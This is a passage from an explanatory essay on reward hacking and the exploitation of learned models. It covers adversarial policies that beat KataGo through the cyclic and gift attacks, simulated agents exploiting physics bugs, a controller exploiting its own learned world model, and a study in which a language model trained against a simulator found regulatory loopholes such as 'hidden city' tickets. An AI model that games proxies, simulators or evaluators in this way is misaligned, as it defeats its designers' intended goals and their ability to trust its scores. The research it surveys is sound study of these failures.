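A swap larger than e in both directions requires the errors about the two policies to add up to more than 2e. Neither error can exceed B, so such a swap is impossible while B is at most e. Solving B = e for h gives the safe horizon.

The older bound that Lobel and Parr improved on adds a further d of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. With d = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 101, the older bound allows an error of 101, which is the entire range of possible returns, so it excludes nothing. The newer bound limits the error to 50.5.

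If the designers tolerate a swap of 1 point, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√d. A model error of 0.01 then allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101, so a hundredfold gain in accuracy buys only about nine times as much horizon. Part of the reason is that the tolerance stays at 1 point while the possible return grows. A designer who would accept a swap worth a tenth of the highest possible return gets much more from a better model, as Lobel and Parr's bound implies:

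| Model error d | Safe horizon, tolerating 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerating a tenth of the highest return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because the button example reaches the limit exactly, with a swap of 1 point in each direction at a horizon of 11.

Even within the safe horizon, a system may choose a policy that is more than e worse in reality, if the model rates it only slightly above the better one. Lobel and Parr show that this loss is limited too. The best policy in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most 2B, which is at most 2 points out of 11 for d = 0.01 and a horizon of 11. This is probably the most useful of the guarantees, because it covers the policy that an optimiser would pick.

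The difficulty in practice is that d is the worst error over all states and actions. A model trained on recorded experience may be badly wrong about situations missing from the recordings, even if it is accurate elsewhere. If d is close to 1, the safe horizon shrinks to about 1 + e, or two steps for a tolerance of 1 point. Experiments with learned world models are needed to show how much harm such errors do when the average prediction is good.

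### What "inevitable" means here

Bhamidipaty and colleagues conclude that exploitation is inevitable when the set of policies is rich enough. Exploitation here means that the two models rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The proof finds this pair by taking a tiny step, so the reversal it guarantees may also be tiny.

The size of the swaps in a given case has to be worked out separately. Bhamidipaty and colleagues did this for a few small models with three states and a discount of 0.9, so that no policy could return more than 10. In one exploitable pair, the models differed by d = 0.81 and the largest swap was 0.66. In another, they differed by only 0.64 but the largest swap was 4.35, so d alone is a poor guide to the damage. The safe-horizon formula allowed for swaps of more than 8 in both cases. The team found these pairs by searching through random models, so they are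 weak evidence of how often large swaps occur.

The theorems also don't show that an optimiser will reach the policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The definition counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as one half of such a pair, even if no system would find it. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it does no harm if the dishwashing reward undervalues that. Simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return matter more, because a system may come across them early in training and then move away from them as it pursues the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues saw the true return rise and then fall in only about a fifth of their experiments, although every proxy they tested at a non-zero angle to the true reward was hackable.

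Skalse and colleagues argue in one passage that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be safely optimised. They are right about hackability, since a learned reward will hardly ever rank all policies exactly as its designers would, but it doesn't follow that such a reward can't be safely optimised. They acknowledge elsewhere that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they suggest that later work should weigh each swap in the ranking by the chance that training will encounter it. Their practical advice, to test a trained policy before deploying it, makes sense either way.

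The question is easier to answer for a small set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the 2022 definition particularly strict, and applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for a corrected proxy. The proxy being unhackable on that set means that if the optimised policy scores higher on the proxy than the reference policy, it is no worse by the true reward. That may be enough for designers who already have an acceptable system, and a proxy can meet this standard while misranking many other policies.

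## What happens when the rules are exact, as in Go?

The theorems cover cases where the reward or the world model is at least slightly wrong. In Go, both can be correct, because a programmer can write down the rules exactly and the designers want the program to win by those rules. If a trained Go program still blunders in positions a beginner would handle, the fault lies in what it has learned.

KataGo, which the programmer David Wu released in 2019, blunders in this way. It is the strongest publicly available Go program and plays ordinary games far better than any human, but strong amateurs have repeatedly beaten it with one simple plan.

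In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. Three stones in a row in the open have eight liberties, so the opponent needs eight moves to capture them. A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it even with the best play. The surest way to keep a group alive is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

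### How the program learns and plays

KataGo follows the method of AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo combines this network with a search through possible continuations. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) compares the policy to a player's intuition and the search to playing out moves in one's head.

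The search builds a tree of continuations from the current position. Each *visit* follows one line of moves through the tree until it reaches a new position, favouring moves that have scored well so far or that the policy gives a high probability. The program then averages the network's value for the new position into the scores of the moves that led there. More visits per move make the program stronger.

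The program trains the network on a huge number of games it plays against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choices and the value to predict who won. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better choices to match.

The network no longer changes during a match, so it is a fixed model of who is winning. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, but Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the search can't follow every line to the end of the game. Instead, it looks for moves that lead to positions to which the network assigns a high value, and an error in those values can mislead it much as a wrong reward would.

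### The attack on KataGo

To look for such errors, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). It learned by much the same method as KataGo, but played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. Its network started with random settings and learned only from the adversary's own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not copy it. At positions in its search where it was KataGo's turn, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the move. The team could run that network on any position but gave the adversary no access to the network's internal settings.

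A random network would lose every game against the full KataGo, so the team started the adversary against early versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, the team moved it on to later versions, and then gave KataGo more search.

The adversary first learned to win by passing. It secured one corner, left a few stray stones in KataGo's much larger area, and passed. KataGo passed in reply, which ended the game. Human players would agree that the stray stones were dead. But under the computer rules that KataGo mostly trained on, the stones stayed on the board and empty areas touching both colours counted for neither player, so KataGo lost. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of its games to an adversary trained with 0.13% as much computing power.

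Gleave and colleagues say that some Go players doubted whether this was a real weakness, since it exists only under computer rules. KataGo did fail by the rules it was playing under. But those rules define winning differently from how most people do, so even Go has a small specification gap.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when further play couldn't change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. When they repeated the training against the patched version, they found the *cyclic attack*. The adversary makes a small living group inside KataGo's area, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring and gradually fills its liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often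 until one move before, when KataGo can no longer save it.

The adversary used 600 visits per move. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, which plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits, which is much stronger than the best humans. KataGo still lost 82% of games with a million visits and 72% with ten million, though the team played only 50 games at each setting. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so extra search helps KataGo but isn't a practical defence.

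Although training this adversary took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, it did not become the better Go player. Even novices can beat it. Judged only by its results against KataGo, it would count as one of the best players in the world. This is Goodhart's law again, since the adversary maximised its results against one fixed opponent and learned to play Go badly.

Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. These rates are low, but a member of the team wrote in a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would be among the 250 best in the world.

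Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online Go server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack to beat several more programs, including FineArt and Sai.

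### Why does the network misjudge a ring?

Wu offered an explanation in comments on the same blog post. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, in which each layer updates every point on the board mainly from the points next to it. Information about a distant liberty therefore has to move between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. A simple way to count liberties under this restriction is for each stone to pass on a running total. In the row of three stones, each end stone passes on a count of 3 and the middle stone adds its own 2, giving the correct total of 8.

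This method works for any group shaped like a tree, with branches but no loops. In a ring, a count passed on by one stone travels all the way around and returns to that stone from the other direction, where it is added again. The network would then overestimate the ring's liberties and rate it as safe.

To avoid double counting, the network would have to track where each count came from, which is harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the simple method is almost always good enough. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

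Wu tested part of this by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's error went away. KataGo also predicts who will end up owning each point of the board, so he could check that closing the ring changed the prediction for that particular group.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by one stone, one with a closed ring and one with a gap. The activity was fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. A version of KataGo trained on ring positions differed from the original in a similar way at the same channels. These results suggest where in the network the error arises, but they don't show that those channels count liberties.

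In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a Go forum thread, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what the network had generalised wrongly. Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!" Earlier in the thread, Wu had said that he tested several other programs around 2020 or 2021, when the weakness first came to light, and found the same errors. In the blog comments, he said he was more than 70% confident in the general idea that convolutional networks and a shortage of examples together cause the errors.

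The blog post's author doubts that liberty counting is the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu answered that the key factor is a large ring, which those problems lack. The board positions he edited support this.

An experiment in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) is harder to reconcile with the liberty-counting idea. The researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. It doesn't have to pass counts around the ring, yet the cyclic attack still worked. Double counting may still explain how convolutional networks go wrong, but it can't be the only cause of this weakness.

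Tseng and colleagues suspect the common cause is self-play. An opponent with the same blind spot won't exploit it, so the program rarely plays the games that would correct it. An idealised form of self-play reaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program trains on a limited number of games against opponents much like itself.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

People can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation, so we might expect a superhuman program to learn this easily too. Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of getting a program to defend against the attack.

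Wu had already tried the simplest defence, which was to train KataGo on the attack. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won almost no games. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated networks, using about half as much computing power as before, and it won 47% of its games against a network from May 2023 at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, that had received more than twice as much of this special training.

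They also tried an arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were against itself. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, so the team trained new ones to attack it.

The third defence was the vision transformer. The team estimated that with 32,768 visits per move it played at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

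| Defence | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
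| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | The same separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence lost to a new attack at some superhuman or near-superhuman setting, and the attack often took little computing power. The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers and the amounts of search differ. The adversary that won 81% of its games used less than 5% as much computing power as the program it beat. The defences still had some value. At 4,096 visits, this newer adversary won only 4% of its games against the version from the arms race, while the original adversary had won almost every game against the undefended KataGo.

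The new cyclic attacks differ from the old ones in the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. Human players find them all about equally easy to handle, but learning some of them doesn't protect KataGo against the rest. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, Wu attributed this to the enormous number of ways a fight around a ring can vary, including how many liberties each group has, whether the ring has an eye and whether the inner group is alive. Self-play covers the corresponding variety in ordinary fights, but little of what the network learns there seems to carry over to rings, and an adversary needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges.

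The gift attack exploits a different error. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The adversary sets up an exchange in which KataGo gives up two stones and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but Wu found that its predictions in these positions stayed the same when he switched to a different version of the rule. He suspects that the network overgeneralised, because the same shape is usually harmless and the choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move. Access to the exact rules therefore didn't ensure that the network learned when each rule matters.

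Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Most of the computing power would go into building that collection, since finding attacks in their arms race took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have kept training it and continued to work on particular blind spots through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, its web page of specially trained versions. According to the same page, neural networks for Go are relatively weak in positions with very large groups or races to capture, the kind of fight the cyclic attack creates.

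The largest recent change is KataGo's move to a new type of network, the transformer. According to its training site, the project uploaded its first transformers to the main training run in August 2026 and began moving self-play to them. The project describes them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer.

The attack on the May 2024 network doesn't show how vulnerable these newer networks are. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, introduced in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), did better than a purely convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions but still misjudged some. Their own transformer shows that this type of network can have the weakness, but they trained it for only 563 days of processor time, compared with more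 than 15,000 for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. KataGo's transformers have a much longer training run behind them, including the games that start from cyclic positions, so the weakness may well be smaller now, though it may not have gone.

### Comparison with perfect play

KataGo also makes mistakes when no adversary is searching for them. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared it with a program that solves certain endgame puzzles exactly. In these puzzles, walls of safe stones divide the unfinished part of the board into small areas. The solver analyses each area separately, then works out the best order of play. The puzzles began as 22 composed problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so one small mistake can lose the game.

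On the 22 original problems, a strong KataGo network chose a correct move 58.2% of the time without search and 73.6% with 100 visits. Husna and Müller also made an easier set of 126 positions by playing out versions of nine of the problems perfectly. On these, KataGo's first move was correct 98.3% of the time with 100 visits. When it played the positions to the end against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept its win in 90.8% of them, probably a lower figure because it had to avoid a losing mistake for the rest of the game.

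More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate increased at first and then began to fall. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search went on. It gave high chances of success to losing moves as well as winning ones, so its estimates barely distinguished between them. Because the rules are exact, a search that followed every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but a shorter search still depends on the network's estimates.

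The 90.8% isn't an estimate of how KataGo does in ordinary endgames, because the composers chose the original problems for their difficulty and many positions in the easier set come from the same few games. Husna and Müller also didn't report how humans do on the puzzles. But their results show that a program can be much stronger than any human and still be some way from perfect.

### Superhuman on average and in the worst case

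A test against a strong human measures something closer to average skill. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, and said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with it. Before the match he had called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

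The best human player needs roughly two extra stones to compete with KataGo, while an amateur using the cyclic attack gave an earlier version nine extra stones and won. The versions and conditions differed, but ordinary improvement between versions can't explain a gap that large.

Both results are possible because a rare flaw hardly lowers an average, as with the robot arm that fails from one starting position in a thousand. Wu estimates that dangerous rings are even rarer than that in ordinary games, so losing to them would hardly lower KataGo's rating. But the same flaw gives a 97% chance of winning to an opponent who can produce a ring in almost every game.

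One commenter on the blog post objected that its title was misleading, because the humans were using a strategy that a program had found with a lot of computing power. The author replied that preparing with a computer is normal in chess and Go, and that the player still has to understand the idea and apply it in new positions. The reply is reasonable, but the commenter is right that "no superhuman Go AIs" goes too far. Although KataGo is worse than a beginner in the positions the adversary creates, it is superhuman in the games people usually play.

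A Go program that plays well on average is good enough for practice or for analysing a normal game, but not when something is searching for its mistakes. That search doesn't have to be hostile. Gleave and colleagues point out that an AI system may be trained to score well with a second, learned system that evaluates its work. If the second system has a blind spot like KataGo's, the training will reward the first for finding it.

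## What happens when the world is replaced by a simulator or a learned model?

A Go program can work out exactly which position follows a move, but nobody can write down the physics of a robot's hand that precisely. Engineers who want to train robots without breaking them have to approximate the physics, either with equations they write themselves or with a network that learns from recordings. Both approximations contain errors, and a policy that does well in one may depend on those errors.

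### Faults in simulated physics

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which took place in MuJoCo, the physics engine from the brick-stacking task. Two teams of simulated players, hiders and seekers, played among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to use the ramps to get over the walls.

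Then the seekers started "box surfing". They climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the program let players apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found a fault in how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

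In an early version, the play area had no edges, and the hiders won by grabbing a wall and running away with it forever. The researchers enclosed the area and penalised players for leaving it. This trick is closer to a specification gap than to a physics fault, although Dharna and colleagues group it with the physics faults. A real person could do the same on an endless plain, so better physics would not have prevented it.

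Evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies the best-scoring candidates, also finds such faults. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe a case from the 1990s in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control a cable that stops landing aircraft, and the score rewarded low forces on the plane. Some programs applied a force that would have wrecked a real aircraft but was too large for the computer to store, so the computer recorded it as zero and gave the program a perfect score.

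### From the simulator to hardware

A simulator without such bugs still differs from a real robot. The simulated friction may be slightly off, and the simulator may leave out slack in the gears or delays in the sensors. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*. A policy trained with only one value of friction may rely on that value.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which means changing the simulator's settings from one training run to the next. If ξ stands for one choice of settings, such as the masses and the friction, training looks for the policy π with the highest average return over all the choices:

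maximise E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn at random

Suppose five values of friction are equally likely. A delicate grip scores 10 at the first value and 2 at the other four, while a firm grip scores 7 at all of them. Training at the first value alone would favour the delicate grip. Randomising friction across all five values during training would favour the firm grip, because it averages 7 and the delicate grip averages 3.6.

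OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) reports a test of the idea in which a robot hand had to turn a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. A policy trained with randomisation reached a median of 50 targets in the simulator but only 13 on the real hand. Randomisation still helped, since a policy trained without it reached a median of 0 on the real hand.

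Domain randomisation varies only the quantities that the simulator contains, and only within the ranges that the designers choose. If the equations leave out the wear on a rubber fingertip, no setting of the other quantities reproduces it exactly, though random pushes during training may make the policy sturdier in general. A policy can also still exploit faults that all the versions share. Box surfing would probably work at many values of friction, because players could push themselves along in every version. Very wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. A robot trained to cope with both ice and sandpaper may walk too carefully on an ordinary floor.

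### Learning the model from recordings

In *model-based reinforcement learning*, the system learns a transition model from data. There are four steps:

1. Run some policy in the real environment and record each state s, the action a and the next state s′.
2. Fit a transition model T_θ to the recordings by adjusting its parameters θ to maximise the sum of log T_θ(s′ | s, a), so that the recorded next states become as probable as possible.
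3. Search for a policy with a high return inside the fitted model.
4. Deploy that policy in the real environment.

Some projects then return to the first step and record what the new policy does, which can correct errors in the model. This isn't possible in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the system must learn from a fixed set of recordings.

The error enters at the second step. The sum includes only recorded transitions, so a wildly wrong prediction about any other situation doesn't increase it. The search in the third step can try actions that nobody recorded, and it will favour them wherever the model overestimates the result.

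Errors also compound, because the model's prediction at one step is its input at the next. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. About 90% of its simulated runs are still right after 10 steps and 37% after 100, but practically none after 2,000. Real errors can fade, or they can grow faster than this if a small mistake leads to a state unlike anything in the recordings. The safe-horizon theorem described earlier puts a bound on the worst-case damage, but only if the model's largest error is known.

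### An agent that cheated in its own learned game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave the best-known early demonstration. It used a scenario from VizDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. Monsters throw fireballs at the player from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An average above 750 counts as solving the task.

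Two networks were trained on 10,000 recorded games of random play. One learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and the other learned to predict the next frame's 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Together they formed a playable imitation of the game. An evolutionary search then chose the 1,088 parameters of a simple controller, using only games played in the imitation.

In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from firing at all in some games and made fireballs disappear as they formed in others. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the model made wrong predictions when the controller reached states unlike those in the recordings. The model's faults were also easier to find because the controller could read the prediction network's internal memory, which they compare to giving a player access to everything inside the game engine.

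The researchers made the learned model harder to exploit by adding randomness. The second network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* determines how widely the program samples from that range. At a higher temperature the fireballs move less predictably, so a trick that depends on one particular prediction often fails. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

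| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired whatever the player did, so the controller wasn't really cheating. It had no fireballs to learn to avoid and no need to look for a loophole.

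At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in the real game than in the learned one, which the added randomness had made harder. But choosing the temperature by the score in the learned game would have selected one of the worst controllers. Finding that 1.15 was best still required testing in the real game. Results at that setting also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 556 steps between games.

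### Short predictions and penalties for uncertainty

Researchers later looked for ways to keep the policy away from the model's errors. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which starts each simulated run from a state that the system has really visited and predicts only a few steps. In the example with a 1% error per step, about 95% of five-step runs would stay correct. The system can still learn long tasks, because the starting states come from every stage of the task and a separate network estimates the rewards beyond the last predicted step. It also keeps collecting real experience. But even a one-step prediction can be wrong if the policy tries an action that the data don't cover.

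Offline methods can't collect that missing experience, so many of them are deliberately pessimistic. MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward for each state and action:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here r is the predicted reward, u is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. A common way to estimate u is to train several networks from different random starting points on the same recordings and compare their predictions, which should agree where data are plentiful and differ where they are scarce. MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) instead ends the simulated run with a large penalty if the uncertainty at some step exceeds a threshold.

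Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 9 and an uncertainty of 4. With λ = 1 the penalised rewards are 4.5 and 5, so the system picks the unfamiliar action. With λ = 2 they are 4 and 1, so it picks the familiar one. If the unfamiliar action is really worth 1, the stronger penalty gains the system 4 points. If it is really worth 9, the system loses 4 points, and the loss will never appear in its recordings because the system never tries the action.

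The penalty also works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the model is wrong. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested something similar on a difficult task in which a simulated dog has to run. Disagreement between several networks' estimates of future reward had a rank correlation of between 0.46 and 0.68 with the size of the error, depending on how the system chose its actions. This made disagreement a useful but imprecise warning. Networks with the same gap in their data can also agree on a wrong answer.

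Spieler and Behnke also added an uncertainty penalty to two existing planning methods. The penalty slightly improved BMPC on two of three groups of tasks but made TD-MPC2 worse on all three.

### World models since 2025

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), learned a model of the video game *Minecraft* from recordings of people playing, then practised inside the model without playing the game itself. In the real game it mined diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, but it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The training penalised the policy for moving far from an imitation of the human players, which should keep it mostly in situations like those in the recordings. The low success rate doesn't show how much the policy still exploited the model's errors, since the task would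 be hard even with a perfect model.

Dream-MPC was built for robot control and plans only a short way ahead. At each step, it uses a learned policy to propose five sequences of actions, improves each one slightly inside the world model, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from the real result.

To check whether the policy exploited the world model, Spieler and Behnke compared the model's predicted returns with the actual returns. The task was to swing up a two-jointed pendulum using 15-step plans, and they ran ten test episodes for each of three training runs. The differences were small. They conclude that the policy "may not exploit the learned model", probably because the plans were short, and add that frequent replanning may also have helped.

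This is encouraging but limited evidence. The test covered one task, on which the system averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000. Predictions of low returns leave less room for the large overestimates that exploitation produces. Dream-MPC also applies little optimisation pressure. This version used the world model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an older planner. In other experiments, longer plans or more rounds of improvement sometimes made the results worse, and Spieler and Behnke suspect that inaccuracies in the model were the cause.

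Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, who also worked on the theorem on exploitable world models, tried to repair the model itself in *RENEW* (2026). Their method relies on the fact that people can easily spot impossible events, such as an object passing through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task. It shows a judge two simulated events and asks which is more realistic. If the question were about performance instead, the judge might prefer a robot that takes a shortcut through a maze wall, and training on that answer would make the exploit worse.

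The method then adjusts the transition model to make the judge's choices more probable. If the model gives two events probabilities p₁ and p₂, the method treats the chance that the judge prefers the first as

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose the model gives a robot a 20% chance of stopping at a wall and an 80% chance of passing through it. The formula predicts that the judge will choose stopping only 20% of the time. When the judge chooses stopping, training raises its probability relative to passing through.

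Each answer carries little information. When the researchers trained models from scratch in small puzzle games, the models needed about a million answers to match or outperform those trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. To reduce the number of answers needed, RENEW asks mainly about situations where several versions of the model disagree. The researchers tested it on mazes, starting with models that had each learned from 500 transitions. They allowed 1,600 answers and compared RENEW with asking about situations at random.

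| Maze size | Correct predictions before repair | After random questions | After RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, random questions made the model less accurate, while RENEW improved its accuracy. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions can overwrite predictions that were already right.

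However, a program that knew the true rules gave all the answers, and human judges would make mistakes. The main results also measure prediction errors and uncertainty, not whether a policy could still exploit the repaired model. In the largest maze, about one prediction in twenty was still wrong, and wrongly predicting that the robot can walk through a single wall may be enough to create a false shortcut.

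### A language model as the simulator

A language model can also serve as the simulator. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) uses one to simulate 72 regulatory environments, each with a set of rules, a role, a task and a points system. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 place those loopholes in invented worlds.

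The model being trained, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, read the rules and the points system and wrote a plan. Google's Gemini-3-flash then identified which of a list of possible actions the plan contained, worked out the consequences from a hidden description of the environment, and counted the points. Training favoured the plans that scored best. The instructions never called for loopholes, and whenever a plan exploited one, the system added a rule against it for the next round.

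One environment awards points for reaching a destination by air as cheaply as possible. The trained model suggested "hidden city" tickets, where the traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination, then skips the last leg. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the ticketed destination.

After ten rounds of six plans each, the trained model had found 61.25% of the loopholes that real authorities later closed. That figure covers only the 32 historical environments. The untrained model also did well when it wrote the same number of plans without any feedback:

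| Environments | Loopholes found after training | Loopholes found by the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 61.25% | 53.75% |
| Planted | 51.95% | 44.15% |
| Planted, in invented worlds | 52.10% | 60.60% |

Training added only 7.5 percentage points on the real regulations. The loopholes and their fixes are public, and the model may have read about some of them before the experiment. In the invented worlds, which the researchers designed to make such knowledge less useful, training did worse than sampling more plans.

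A plan that scores well may exploit the regulations or Gemini's simulation of them. The planted loopholes don't help distinguish the two, because the researchers wrote them into both the rules and the simulation. In the historical environments, a match with a real amendment is good evidence that the loophole was in the rules, because somebody outside the experiment thought it needed closing. About 91% of the trained model's plans in these environments matched at least one amendment. Gemini also judged the matches, but it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sampled cases.

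Liu and colleagues also checked the simulator by having two human reviewers look at how Gemini had translated 64 plans into actions. The reviewers accepted 89.8% of the readings, but for plans in which Gemini had recorded at least one action, both accepted the reading only 74% of the time. Some rewards therefore probably depended on misreadings, which training could have reinforced.

In the second check, Liu and colleagues showed the policy model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. They take this as evidence that the model was exploiting the rules rather than whatever the simulator tends to score highly. The argument is weak, because a system can exploit a simulator without being able to predict its scores, as long as training rewards the plans that score well. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had only 1,088 parameters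 and couldn't have answered such a question, but the search still found movements that made fireballs vanish.

The size of the scores is much weaker evidence about the rules than the matches are. In a social-media environment, the trained model's best score was about 25 times the best score from repeated prompting without training. That ratio depends on the points system and on the consequences the researchers wrote into the simulation, so it doesn't estimate what anyone would gain in reality.

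After removing near-duplicates, Liu and colleagues found that 12.8% of the plans for historical environments matched no known amendment. These plans are the hardest to classify, because some may be real loopholes that nobody has closed and others may work only in the simulation. The researchers caution that such plans need separate feasibility checks. They didn't try any of them on a real institution, for ethical reasons, so a legal expert would have to review each one.

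## What happens when the judge is a learned model of human preferences?

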